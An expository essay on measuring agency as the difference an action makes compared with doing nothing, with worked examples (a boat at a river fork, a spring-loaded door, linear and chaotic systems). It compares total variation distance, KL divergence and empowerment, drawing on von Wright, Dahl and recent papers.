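# Measuring agency by the difference actions make compared with inaction

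## Agency, action and inaction: the ideas and one example

Agency is the capacity to choose among possible futures by acting. The driver of a train has more of it than a passenger does, and a stone on the track has none. Attempts to measure agency start from the question of how much of what happens is up to a given system and how much would have happened without it. One natural way to answer is to compare the future that follows when the system acts with the future that follows when it does nothing. The more these futures differ, the more of the outcome was up to the system, and if they are alike, the action made no difference.

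Comparing action with inaction leaves out intention, which most philosophers put first. On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a being is an agent if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The usual causal version adds that the right beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the movement in the right way. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has acted, because she meant to turn on the light, even though she never meant to alert anyone. A measure of difference ignores what she meant. This makes it easier to apply to simple organisms, which may have no beliefs or intentions, and critics complain that the standard account demands too much of them. But Luca Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022) that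 "making a difference" is too broad as a definition, since the sun makes a difference when it causes sunburn, so even a large difference cannot be enough for agency.

### A boat at a fork

A boat drifts down a river towards a fork with three channels. The current is most likely to carry it into the middle one. The pilot can leave the rudder alone, steer left or steer right. Steering usually works but sometimes fails.

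| What the pilot does | Left channel | Middle channel | Right channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the rudder alone (inaction) | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Steers left | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Steers right | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Each row is an *outcome distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible outcome for a given action and observation time. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) builds an account of cause and effect from such distributions. For each available action *a*, an agent has a distribution P_a over outcomes, and it decides by picking the action whose distribution it likes best. The table doesn't include the agent's preferences, so it is the same for a pilot who wants the left channel as for one who dreads it.

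The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made the comparison with inaction part of the concept of action. In his view, to act is to interfere with the course of nature, which would have run differently if the agent had not acted. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) develops this idea in formal logic, using the example of cutting the tape on a parcel. Cutting the tape leads to one of several possible futures but does not determine which one. Not cutting it would have led to one of a different set of futures, so the cut contributes to whichever future follows it.

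The boat example shows why a measure of agency needs more than a list of possible futures. The rudder changes the probabilities of entering the three channels, but all three stay possible whatever the pilot does, so the list stays the same.

The table also helps to distinguish two things that the word "agency" tends to conflate. The pilot has the *capacity* to make a difference because the rows of the table differ, but the difference she *actually makes* on a given trip depends on the row she picks. A pilot who wants the middle channel and keeps her hands off the rudder has the full capacity, but what she does is the same as inaction. Ferrero stresses that one can possess agency without exercising it, as an unconscious person does. He also says that someone who lets the wind blow in her sails while she watches, ready to correct the course, is exercising agency, so a pilot fully in charge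 can look the same from the bank as one who is asleep.

If the cable between wheel and rudder snaps, the three rows become identical and the pilot loses the capacity, at least over the choice of channel. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, makes the same qualification using a Mr Jones whose garden sprinkler breaks. He has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be free to walk around his garden. Measures based on effects give no weight to turning the disconnected wheel. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) includes a deliberately weak notion of action that would count it, because it requires only that the agent could have done something else, even if the rest of the future is the same either way.

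### Seeing, doing and what would have been

The percentages in the table describe what happens when the pilot steers, and it may not be possible to work them out from a log of past trips. The textbook illustration is a barometer. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and soon afterwards brings a storm. Seeing the mercury fall is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but forcing it down by hand is not, because that does not change the air pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this case against the simple theory that a cause is whatever raises the probability of its effect. A storm is more probable when the mercury has fallen than when it has not, even though the mercury does not cause the storm.

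Forcing the mercury down is an *intervention*, which causal models define exactly. A causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable that depends on others in the model. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If an intervention then sets the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3, because intervening on the flame changes its effects and not its causes.

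The notation for this is do(*a*), which means setting an action to *a* regardless of what would normally have caused it. P(Y | do(*a*)) is the distribution of the outcome Y when someone sets the action this way. P(Y | *a*) is the distribution of Y among the cases in which *a* happened to occur, and the two generally differ. In a simulation in *Understanding Pearl's front door magic part I* (2019), the conditional probabilities gave a misleading picture of how rain affects energy. The programmer had to set the amount of rain directly to see that more rain causes more energy.

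The river example can have the same problem. Suppose pilots steer left mostly on days when the wind is already pushing boats to the left. In the log, boats with the rudder turned left will then enter the left channel more than 80% of the time, and the excess is due to the wind. The table avoids this bias because its rows are do-probabilities. Some papers include intervention in the definition of an action. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), for example, defines an action as an intervention on some variables, paired with a set of variables whose values the agent then gets to observe.

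A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in this very case had something been different. In the grill example, one counterfactual is that this meat would have been rare had the flame been low. The grill's equations involve no chance, so we can calculate the answer. In the boat example, if a pilot steered left and the boat went left, it is harder to tell whether the boat would have gone left anyway.

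The table does not show whether a boat that steered left and entered the left channel would have gone there without steering. Of 100 boats whose pilots steer left, about 80 enter the left channel. If the same pilots had not touched the rudder, about 10 boats would have entered it. Those 10 might all be among the 80, or they might all be among the 20 that steered left but did not enter the left channel, which is unlikely but consistent with the percentages. So between none and one in eight of the successful boats would have gone left without steering. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the currents on a particular trip respond to the rudder. Interventional probabilities describe what an action tends to do, so they are not enough to determine a counterfactual about a single trip.

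### What to compare with, and when to look

A *baseline* is the distribution over outcomes against which we measure the effect of an action. For the boat, the obvious baseline is the top row, and *inaction*, or the null action, is whatever the system does or fails to do in that row. Other possible baselines are an even chance of each channel and the average over what pilots on this river usually do.

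Writers with quite different aims have needed a point of comparison like this. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines the harm an action does by comparing the utility a person received with the utility they would have received under a default action. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that disturb their surroundings as little as possible, discusses comparing an action with a "noop", the action of doing nothing. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines whether someone intended to perform an action by comparing it with a chosen *reference set* of alternatives, which can vary with the action and need not include every other action.

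Even in the river example, the measured effect of steering left depends on what it is compared with. Steering left cuts the chance of taking the middle channel from 80% to 10% compared with leaving the rudder untouched, but it makes no difference to that chance compared with steering right, which also gives 10%.

The *horizon* is the number of steps between the action and the point at which we measure the outcome. Exposure to measles produces a rash about two weeks later, so someone who checks for a rash after three days will conclude that the exposure did nothing. A horizon can also be too long. If all three channels in the boat example empty into one lake, an hour later the boat is in the lake whatever the pilot did. A difference that was large at the fork has disappeared, unless the outcome also includes the time of arrival or the state of the hull.

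### Two distances between distributions

Comparing two outcome distributions with a single number requires a formula. Two formulas recur, and two coins can show how they work, one fair and one that lands heads one time in eight.

The *total variation distance* is the largest gap in probability that two distributions give to any one event. When the outcomes form a list, it equals half the sum of the gaps over all of them:

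TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The coins' probabilities differ by 0.375 for both heads and tails, so their total variation distance is 0.375. The scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no possible outcome in common. The distance is also the smallest possible share of cases in which paired outcomes from the two distributions differ. If the coins are tossed in pairs and rigged to match as often as their individual probabilities allow, they still differ in 37.5% of pairs.

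The *KL divergence* (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the expected log ratio of the two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Each outcome has a log ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*. An outcome twice as probable under P as under Q has a log ratio of 1 bit, one four times as probable has 2 bits, and one half as probable has −1 bit. The average of these log ratios, weighted by each outcome's probability under P, is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same.

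KL divergence is not symmetric. The divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.60 bits, while that of the biased coin from the fair one is about 0.46. For a coin with tails on both sides, the divergence from the fair coin is exactly 1 bit, but the divergence of the fair coin from the two-tailed one is infinite. MathWorld's *Relative Entropy* states that the divergence of P from Q is infinite whenever P gives some probability to an outcome to which Q gives none. If Q is the baseline, a system that does something impossible under the baseline therefore gets an infinite score, however rarely it succeeds. Total variation distance is always between 0 and 1, and is 0.5 for the fair and two-tailed coins.

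A bound in *Shannon Entropy and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* implies that the KL divergence in bits is at least about 2.9 times the square of the total variation distance, so a small divergence guarantees a small distance. But the distance can be small even when the divergence is infinite, which happens if the baseline gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs only rarely.

### Four positions

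Four measures of agency, or families of measures, build on these ideas. The *difference from inaction* is the distance between the outcome distributions under an action and under inaction. *Empowerment* is the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions can transmit to a later outcome. *Optimisation power* is how improbable it would be, under the baseline, to get an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. *Responsiveness* is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

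They differ on what counts as doing nothing. This can be ambiguous even for a pilot with a rudder. If an autopilot has been holding the course for an hour, "nothing" could mean that it keeps holding the course or that someone switches it off.

They also differ on outcomes that would have come about anyway. Suppose there is a second pilot on board who will steer left if the first does not. The first pilot steers left and the boat goes left, as it very probably would have without her. Philosophers call this *preemption*, meaning that a backup would have produced the outcome if the actual cause had not. A comparison with what would otherwise have happened gives the first pilot almost no credit, although she turned the wheel.

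The remaining dispute is whether any of these measures can be used to find an agent that nobody has pointed out beforehand. In the river example, someone has already decided that the pilot is the system of interest, the rudder positions are her actions and the channels are the outcomes. A running program has no such labels, so anyone measuring its agency has to choose them first or find a way to discover them.

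## Measuring agency as the difference from doing nothing

Von Wright, for whom acting meant interfering with the course of nature, used a door to work out the idea. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), he argues that someone can open a door only if it is closed and is not about to open "of itself". If a spring pulls the door open whenever it closes, nobody can open it, though someone could still close it or hold it shut. A description of an act must therefore include three states of the world: the initial state, the end state, and the end state that would have come about if the agent had stayed passive. For a door that is either open or closed, this gives four elementary acts.

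| Act | At the start | At the end, had the agent stayed passive | At the end, after the act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the door | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Closing the door | Open | Open | Closed |
| Keeping the door open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Keeping the door closed | Closed | Open | Closed |

The last two columns differ in every row, although the start and the end can be the same. Someone who holds a door open against a spring leaves it as she found it, so measuring her agency by comparing before with after would give zero.

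Von Wright had no name for the state that passivity would have produced. Segerberg, in *Getting Started*, a history of the logic of action, calls it the *null-point* and writes the comparison as a function. From a starting point x, F(1) is where the agent's action leads and F(0) is where doing nothing would have led. The agent produces a state of affairs if it does not hold at x, would not hold at F(0) and holds at F(1). Segerberg also finds a forerunner in St Anselm, who almost nine hundred years before von Wright explained "doing so that *p*" as making *p* the case when it was not. Anselm's version compares only the start and the end, so it leaves out actions that keep things as they are, such as holding a door in place.

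The definition has a problem when there are several agents. Segerberg then takes the null-point to be where the world would go if everybody did nothing, in keeping with von Wright, for whom "of itself" means by natural causes alone. But a state of affairs that would be absent if everyone were passive may be present after what everyone did, even though one particular agent contributed nothing to it. Segerberg concedes that his formalism can't rule this out. To measure one agent's contribution, we have to suppose that this agent is passive and the others respond as they normally would. This creates another problem when one of the others is ready to do the same thing.

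Von Wright's scheme also requires certainty: acting must guarantee the result, and not acting must guarantee its absence. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* objects that this is too strong, and the pilot at the fork has neither guarantee. The paper instead compares sets of possible futures, but this doesn't capture the rudder's effect, so the comparison has to use probabilities.

### The formula

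The nearest thing to a numerical version of von Wright's comparison comes from political science. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), starts from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. His example is a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays if Dahl does nothing. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%. Dahl writes p₁ for the probability of the response given the action and p₂ for its probability given "no action on my part", and defines the amount of power as

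M = p₁ − p₂

which here is 0.98. If Dahl merely asks politely and the chance stays at 1%, M is 0. It can also be negative. A father whose requests to mow the lawn always send his son off swimming, when the boy would otherwise have stayed at home, has an M of −1. Dahl points out that none of this depends on what the person exercising the power intends.

Dahl uses conditional probabilities and deliberately avoids the question of whether power is a kind of causation. In one of his cases, the president of a company announces policies and the top officials comply at once, but every policy came to him from the head of the sales department. Compliance is very probable given an announcement, but we don't know from this what would happen if the president announced a policy he had thought of himself. Dahl uses the case to argue that we must find out whose attempt came first. The do-notation represents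 what would happen if someone set the announcement directly.

One of the proposals for low-impact AI systems in *Low impact agency* uses a formula with the same structure. For each event in a set of possible future events, it compares the probability given that the system took action *a* with the probability given the null action, using the same background information in both cases. The designers want this difference to be close to zero, whereas in a measure of agency, a large difference is a sign of a capable agent.

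Putting these together gives the difference from inaction:

Difference(a) = D( P(Y | do(a)), P(Y | do(nothing)) )

Y is the outcome at a chosen horizon and D is a distance between distributions. This general formula is a reconstruction. Von Wright compared action with passivity but did not quantify the difference, Dahl quantified it for one response by one person, and the low-impact proposal penalized side effects. When there are only two outcomes and D is the total variation distance, the formula gives the absolute value of Dahl's M, so Dahl's threat to Jones scores 0.98.

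### What the pilot did and what she could have done

The formula's value for the action taken is the difference the agent made. Its maximum over all available actions measures the agent's capacity, or how much difference it could have made.

If the pilot steers left instead of leaving the rudder alone, the probability of the left channel rises by 0.7, that of the middle channel falls by 0.7 and that of the right channel stays the same. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, or 0.7. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the probabilities under steering to those under inaction, weighted by the probabilities under steering. The left channel is eight times as probable as under inaction, a log ratio of 3 bits. The middle channel is one eighth as probable, a log ratio of −3 bits, and the right channel contributes nothing. The divergence is therefore 0.8 ×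 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 bits. Steering right gives the same figures by symmetry, and leaving the rudder alone gives 0. The pilot's capacity is therefore 0.7 by total variation distance, or 2.1 bits by KL divergence, on every trip, including those on which she does nothing.

Making zero difference while having a positive capacity is close to what von Wright calls *forbearance*. An agent forbears to do something if she can do it and doesn't. The pilot who lets her boat drift forbears to steer. Once the cable to the rudder has snapped, her capacity is zero too, so she can no longer forbear to steer.

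Von Wright's remarks on ability also expose a weakness in the maximum. He says that if he happened to open a door with a complicated lock by fumbling at it, he could not claim that he *can* open such doors. He would have to succeed on most occasions when he tried. But the maximum includes any sequence of movements a person could physically make, whether or not she knows it is the right one. Someone standing in front of a safe whose combination she has never seen therefore has a capacity of 1, because one of her available actions opens it. We could restrict the maximum to strategies she could follow given what she knows. This would solve the problem with the safe, but we would then have to find out what she knows, and much of the measure's appeal is that it doesn't require this.

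### How the two distances come apart

Total variation distance and KL divergence both give the pilot a high score, but they can still produce different rankings of who has made more difference.

Suppose there is also a narrow creek that a drifting boat enters once in a million trips. A rower gets her boat into it one time in five, and on her other trips the boat goes wherever it would have drifted. Her total variation distance from inaction is about 0.2, much less than the pilot's 0.7, but her KL divergence is about 3.3 bits, well above the pilot's 2.1.

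The two measures disagree because total variation distance counts how much probability moved, regardless of where, while KL divergence gives extra weight to outcomes that were very improbable under inaction. The pilot's total variation distance of 0.7 means steering changes the channel on at least 70% of trips, however the currents behave. Under KL divergence, the rower scores higher for occasionally reaching the creek than the pilot does for reliably turning left. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. If we measure the divergence of inaction from rowing instead of rowing from inaction, the rower's 3.3 bits fall to about 0.3, while the pilot's figure stays at 2.1.

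Total variation distance and KL divergence also behave differently as the number of affected things grows. Dahl thought there was no valid way to combine the size of a change in probability with the number of people whose behaviour changes. He could almost certainly make ten students attend a Friday examination, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit, and he said that the question of who had more power couldn't be answered. Suppose a warden raises each driver's chance of leaving on time from 10% to 50%. For one driver, the total variation distance is 0.4 and the KL divergence is about 0.74 bits. For a hundred drivers who decide independently, the KL divergence is a hundred times as large, about 74 bits, while the total variation distance is almost 1, its maximum. This difference matters when a system's reach varies.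 MacDermott and colleagues observe that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of members of the public. As users were added, total variation distance would soon almost stop growing. KL divergence would keep rising, but whether a small effect on a million people should outrank a large effect on ten depends on what we want to measure.

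### The linear case

The boat's probabilities come from a table. For a system that follows known equations, we can derive the difference from inaction, and the simplest case is a linear one:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, which may be a list of several numbers, and u(t) is what the agent puts in at that step. The matrix A determines how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B determines how the input enters. Applying the equation twice gives

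x(2) = A² x(0) + A B u(0) + B u(1)

and after n steps

x(n) = Aⁿ x(0) + Σ A^(n−1−k) B u(k), summed over k from 0 to n−1.

If doing nothing means that every input is zero, the sum vanishes and only Aⁿ x(0) is left. Subtracting this from the state with action gives

x(n) with action − x(n) without it = Σ A^(n−1−k) B u(k).

Each input contributes separately to the difference and is multiplied by A once for each step that remains after it enters. The starting state cancels out, so the same input makes the same difference wherever the system starts. Outside disturbances also cancel out if they enter additively and are the same in both runs. In a nonlinear system, the difference an input makes can depend on the starting state and the disturbances. For example, a light tap topples a pencil balanced on its point but barely moves one lying on a table.

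In the scalar case, x and A are single numbers and B is 1. The agent gives one push of size 1 at the start and then stops. After n steps, the push has been multiplied by A a total of n − 1 times.

| Steps after the push | Damping system (A = 0.9) | Amplifying system (A = 1.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9⁹ = 0.39 | 1.1⁹ = 2.36 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 107 |

Both agents did the same thing, and after one step their pushes have made exactly the same difference. But after fifty steps, the push in the amplifying system has made over ten thousand times as much difference as the other. A comparison of two agents by this measure can therefore depend on when we measure and on how their surroundings change the effect of a push over time.

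The measured difference can depend just as much on which variable we observe. Suppose we push a cart whose velocity falls by a tenth at each step because of friction. After ten steps, its velocity differs from that of an unpushed cart by 0.39, as in the table, but its position differs by about 6.1. As the horizon grows, the difference in velocity goes to 0 and the difference in position approaches 10. An observer who records only velocity will therefore conclude that the push soon stopped mattering, even though its effect on position kept growing.

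### From states back to distributions

The figures so far are gaps between states, but the formula uses the distance between distributions. In a system without chance, each run has a single outcome with probability 1. If the outcome is the exact state, any gap means the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, whether the gap is 107 or 0.006.

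This result is less extreme when each step adds an independent, normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 1. One step after the push, the total variation distance from inaction is 0.38 in both systems. After ten steps it is 0.07 in the damping system and 0.18 in the amplifying one. In the amplifying system, the gap between the states has more than doubled by then, but the push is harder to detect because the system amplifies the disturbances too. In the long run, the distance goes to 0 in the damping system and levels off at about 0.17 in the amplifying one.

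Grouping outcomes also makes the difference depend on the starting state, which cancels out when we compare exact states. Suppose we ask only whether the damped state is above 1 after ten steps. From a start at 0, the state is 0.39 with the push and would also be below 1 without it, so the difference from inaction is 0. From a start at 2, the state is 1.08 with the push and would be 0.70 without it, so the difference is 1.

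### Why every twitch can count

In chaotic systems, the measured agency depends almost entirely on the choice of groups. Small differences in these systems grow rapidly until they are as large as the range of possible states. A simple example takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and drops the whole-number part. Two runs that begin a millionth apart are about half the range apart after nineteen steps, and from then on they have no visible relation to each other.

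The weather around the pilot is a system of this kind. When she scratches her nose she stirs the air, and some months later the exact arrangement of clouds may be quite different as a result. If the outcome is the exact state of the atmosphere and the starting conditions are fixed, scratching her nose and steering the boat both have a total variation distance of 1 from doing nothing. Every small movement gets the maximum score, so the measure can't distinguish one agent from another.

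Describing outcomes more coarsely restores the distinction. Which channel the boat enters depends on the rudder and not on the nose, while the number of storms over the next decade presumably depends on neither. Uncertainty about the starting conditions has a similar effect. If the first number in the doubling example is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then so is the number twenty steps later, with or without a push of a millionth, and the difference from inaction is exactly 0. The same twitch can therefore score 1 or 0, depending on how finely we describe the outcome and how much we know about the start.

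John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, has an idea called *optimisation at a distance* that can serve as a rule for choosing the groups. He considers only systems that steer things far away from themselves. Without this restriction, anyone could draw a boundary around a rock, call whatever crosses the boundary an action, and declare that the rock "wants" to do what it does. Two parts of a causal model are far apart, in Wentworth's sense, if many layers of variables lie between them. For example, a party next month is far from today's planning because the state of the world on each day in between is a layer.

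Wentworth then relies on what he calls the Telephone Theorem. According to the theorem, distant parts of a model affect each other only through a summary, usually a small one, of the information that survives passing through all the layers between them. He identifies a system's actions with the contents of the outgoing summary. A person's hair and skin collide with air molecules all day, but almost none of this affects anything distant except through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. The summary also stays much the same if we shift the boundary a little, so it matters little whether we draw it around a driver or around her car.

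This suggests choosing a distant outcome and counting only the differences from inaction that still affect it. The rock then scores close to zero, since a room develops in nearly the same way with or without a rock in the corner. But the rule would still count body heat, which affects the later temperature, even though few people would call giving it off an action. And if the three channels all empty into one lake, steering would hardly count as action, which seems wrong for a pilot who cares about the view.

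One reader objected along similar lines that bacteria follow chemical gradients, which looks like agency, even though the chemicals are right beside them. Wentworth replied that a bacterium steers its own future state, which is far away in time. He is content to exclude agents that care about nothing distant, even as a means to something else, because they would hardly matter to anyone outside their corner of the universe. He presents distance as only one of the necessary conditions for agency.

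### The case for the measure

The strongest argument for measuring agency as the difference from inaction is that we need to know so little to do it. We need a list of actions with one marked as doing nothing, a description of the outcomes, and a way to find the probabilities. The formula doesn't refer to beliefs, goals or inner workings, so we can apply it in the same way to a bacterium, a company or a program. Observers who disagree about what a system is trying to do can still agree on its score.

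We can also estimate the probabilities by experiment. The pilot could steer left on a hundred trips and leave the rudder alone on another hundred, choosing between the two at random so that the wind doesn't bias the comparison. The estimated gap in the left channel's share will then usually be within about ten percentage points of the true 70. A clinical trial with an untreated group works the same way. An agent can also run this experiment on itself. *Disentangling reafferent effects by doing nothing* studies artificial agents that do not know in advance which changes they cause, in surroundings that may also change on their own or because of another agent. By doing nothing for a while, such an agent can learn what happens without it and so distinguish its own effects from other changes.

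This approach sets the action by hand, which gives it an advantage over measures that rely on how a system's behaviour happens to vary. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) trains two predictors of what a small neural system will sense next, one that receives the system's action and one that does not, and calls the gap between their performances *agency gain*. A constant action produces no gain, because the predictor that does not receive the action learns its effect as part of how the world works. When the experimenters trained the system to maximise agency gain directly, it settled on a nearly constant action and the gain fell to zero. The gain lasted only when the system instead compared four candidate actions, one of them zero, and carried out the one for which the two predictions differed most.

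*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) includes a condition close to difference from inaction in its definition of agency. Under this *effect* condition, actions must change what happens next beyond what the current state already predicts. But a further condition, *choice*, requires that the state not fully determine the action. A pilot who steers left on every trip fails this condition and would also have no agency gain. Her difference from inaction is still 0.7, which seems like the better answer because most of those boats would have gone down the middle without her.

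The measure also gives zero to a system that changes nothing, even if it moves a lot. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns against confusing motion with control and tests for this with a small system that moves from state to state but has only one action available in each. The paper's measure, like the capacity reading, depends on having different actions to choose from, so it is exactly zero at horizons of one, two and three steps. The double pendulum, the reference case in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, is a physical example. It swings chaotically and is very hard to predict, but it has no actions to compare, so its motion adds nothing to its score.

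People can score zero in the same way. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power if he sends traffic left or right at a junction where most cars would have gone straight ahead. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, cites the political theorist Brian Barry for the general point that getting what you want without intervening is no evidence that you have power. Abizadeh himself defends the idea that some agents have structural power, which he admits clashes with the intuition that power operates only through what agents intentionally do. If he is right, an agent can score zero on this measure and still be powerful.

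## Measuring agency as the range of futures an agent can bring about

The difference from inaction measures how far an agent can shift the outcome from what would happen if it did nothing, but not how many different outcomes it can bring about. Suppose a river delta has sixteen channels and a boat left alone always takes the first. One pilot can only switch the boat to the second channel, while another can reliably steer it into any of the sixteen. Both pilots have a total variation distance from inaction of 1, the maximum, although the second has far more control over where the boat goes.

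On a rival view, agency is the degree to which the results of an agent's available actions can be told apart. Doing nothing is then just another option, or not an option at all if the agent can't stop acting. The usual measure on this view is *empowerment*, which gives the first pilot 1 bit and the second 4 bits.

### From counting moves to counting bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a general substitute for the utility functions that designers of adaptive systems write by hand for each task. They noticed that quite different goods all increase what an agent can do. Sugar gives a bacterium more chances to move and reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting moves isn't enough, because two moves may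 have the same result and one move may have different results on different occasions.

Their solution was to treat actions as a signal. In information theory, a *channel* is anything that turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, such as a telephone line, and its *capacity* is the most information that an output can carry about the input. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to a later outcome:

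Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)

Here p(a) is a mix of the available actions, and I(A; Y), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits that the outcome Y reveals on average about the action A. Written out, it is

I(A; Y) = Σ p(a) D(P_a ‖ P̄), where P̄ = Σ p(a) P_a.

P_a is the outcome distribution under do(*a*), and P̄ is the average of these distributions, weighted by each action's probability in the mix. Mutual information is therefore the average KL divergence of P_a from P̄, using the same weights.

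*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the maximum as a thought experiment in which we can change how often each input occurs. The mix therefore doesn't predict what the agent will do. A pilot who steers left on every trip transmits nothing, since an onlooker already knows what she will do, but she has the same empowerment as any other pilot with the same boat. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, mutual information is also symmetric between action and outcome, so it doesn't show which influences the other. Capacity is causal because we assume complete control over the input when we calculate it.

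If there is no noise, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different results. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) recommends a standard algorithm, Blahut–Arimoto, for noisy cases. The boat at the fork is noisy but symmetric enough to work out by hand. If the pilot mixes her three options evenly, each channel has a probability of one third, which amounts to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about where the boat will go. Once we know what she did, about 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain, because the boat still goes astray on one trip in five. Her empowerment is the difference:

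log₂ 3 − 0.92 ≈ 0.66 bits

No other mix gives a higher figure, because the 0.92 bits are the same for every option and three outcomes allow at most 1.58 bits of uncertainty. She would have the full 1.58 bits if the rudder worked perfectly and none if the cable snapped.

Each of the three options, including leaving the rudder alone, diverges from the blend by 0.66 bits. Leaving the rudder alone scores zero by definition when agency is measured as the difference from inaction. Under the present measure, it is as good a way of choosing the middle channel as steering left is of choosing the left one.

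In the original definition, Y is the state of the agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if we consider only which page is showing, but different results if we include what the reader feels. They settle such questions by asking what the agent perceives. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices the firing. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as measuring both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

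This lets an agent calculate its empowerment from its own data, but it's a drawback for someone measuring agency from outside. A blindfolded pilot would score zero if she never found out which channel she had entered, even though her boat went where she steered it. The comparisons below therefore use the channel itself as the outcome, whether or not the pilot can see it.

Empowerment also depends on where the agent is. In one experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on a grid with a signal source in the middle and used an evolutionary algorithm to design the best sensor for each starting position. Each sensor had at most 20 possible readings, which caps empowerment at log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. Over four steps, an agent starting at the source reached this cap. An agent starting 20 cells away along both axes reached only 2.81 bits with the same moves, because four steps at that distance hardly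 change the signal it senses.

### Why the difference from inaction is never smaller

Empowerment and the KL divergence from inaction are both in bits, and a short derivation connects them. For any baseline *q* and any mix of actions,

Σ p(a) D(P_a ‖ q) = I(A; Y) + D(P̄ ‖ q).

The left side is the average divergence of the actions from the baseline. It is the sum of the actions' average divergence from their blend, which is the mutual information, and the blend's divergence from the baseline. In the boat example, the three options diverge from inaction by 0, 2.1 and 2.1 bits, which averages 1.4 bits for an even blend. Of this, 0.66 bits is mutual information and 0.74 bits is the blend's divergence from a drifting boat.

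The last term is never negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the average divergence from the baseline, and the average can't exceed the largest divergence. This is true for every mix, including the one that maximises the mutual information. So when the baseline is inaction, *the largest KL divergence from inaction is never below empowerment*.

For one particular baseline the two sides are equal, which gives a second definition of empowerment:

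Empowerment = min over q of max over a of D(P_a ‖ q)

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits this classical result to Gallager and Ryabko and notes that we can think of capacity as the radius of a family of distributions. If each action's outcome distribution is a point, empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. The ideal baseline is the centre of the ball, which for the boat is an even chance of each channel. The difference from inaction uses inaction's own point as the baseline, and the farthest point from there is at least one radius away. The picture is loose because KL divergence is not symmetric, but it shows why the measure makes sense even when nobody is sending messages. *The Rényi Capacity and Center* (2016) likewise treats capacity as a measure of the spread of a set of distributions, separate from its role in communication.

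The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose another boat's rudder turns only left, so its pilot can steer left or drift. The rower from the earlier example, who gets into a narrow creek one time in five, can row or drift.

| Agent | Largest total variation distance from inaction | Largest KL divergence from inaction | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot with a full rudder | 0.7 | 2.1 bits | 0.66 bits |
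| Pilot whose rudder turns only left | 0.7 | 2.1 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Rower near the creek | 0.2 | 3.3 bits | 0.11 bits |

If the pilot can no longer steer right, her empowerment falls by a third, but her difference from inaction stays the same. The rower ranks first by KL divergence but last by empowerment. She is about 200,000 times as likely to enter the creek when she rows as when she drifts. But empowerment compares rowing with the mix of rowing and drifting that maximises her mutual information. Under that mix, she would row on about 38% of trips and enter the creek on almost 8% of all trips, so rowing makes her less than three times as likely to enter the creek as the mix does.

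Empowerment also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of options, so a single very improbable success can't make it infinite. This makes it better than the KL divergence from inaction for ranking agents by how much they can choose.

When inaction is among the options, the two measures are either both positive or both zero. They are zero if every option has the same outcome distribution. If any two options have different distributions, the choice between them can transmit information, and at least one of them must differ from inaction, so both measures are positive.

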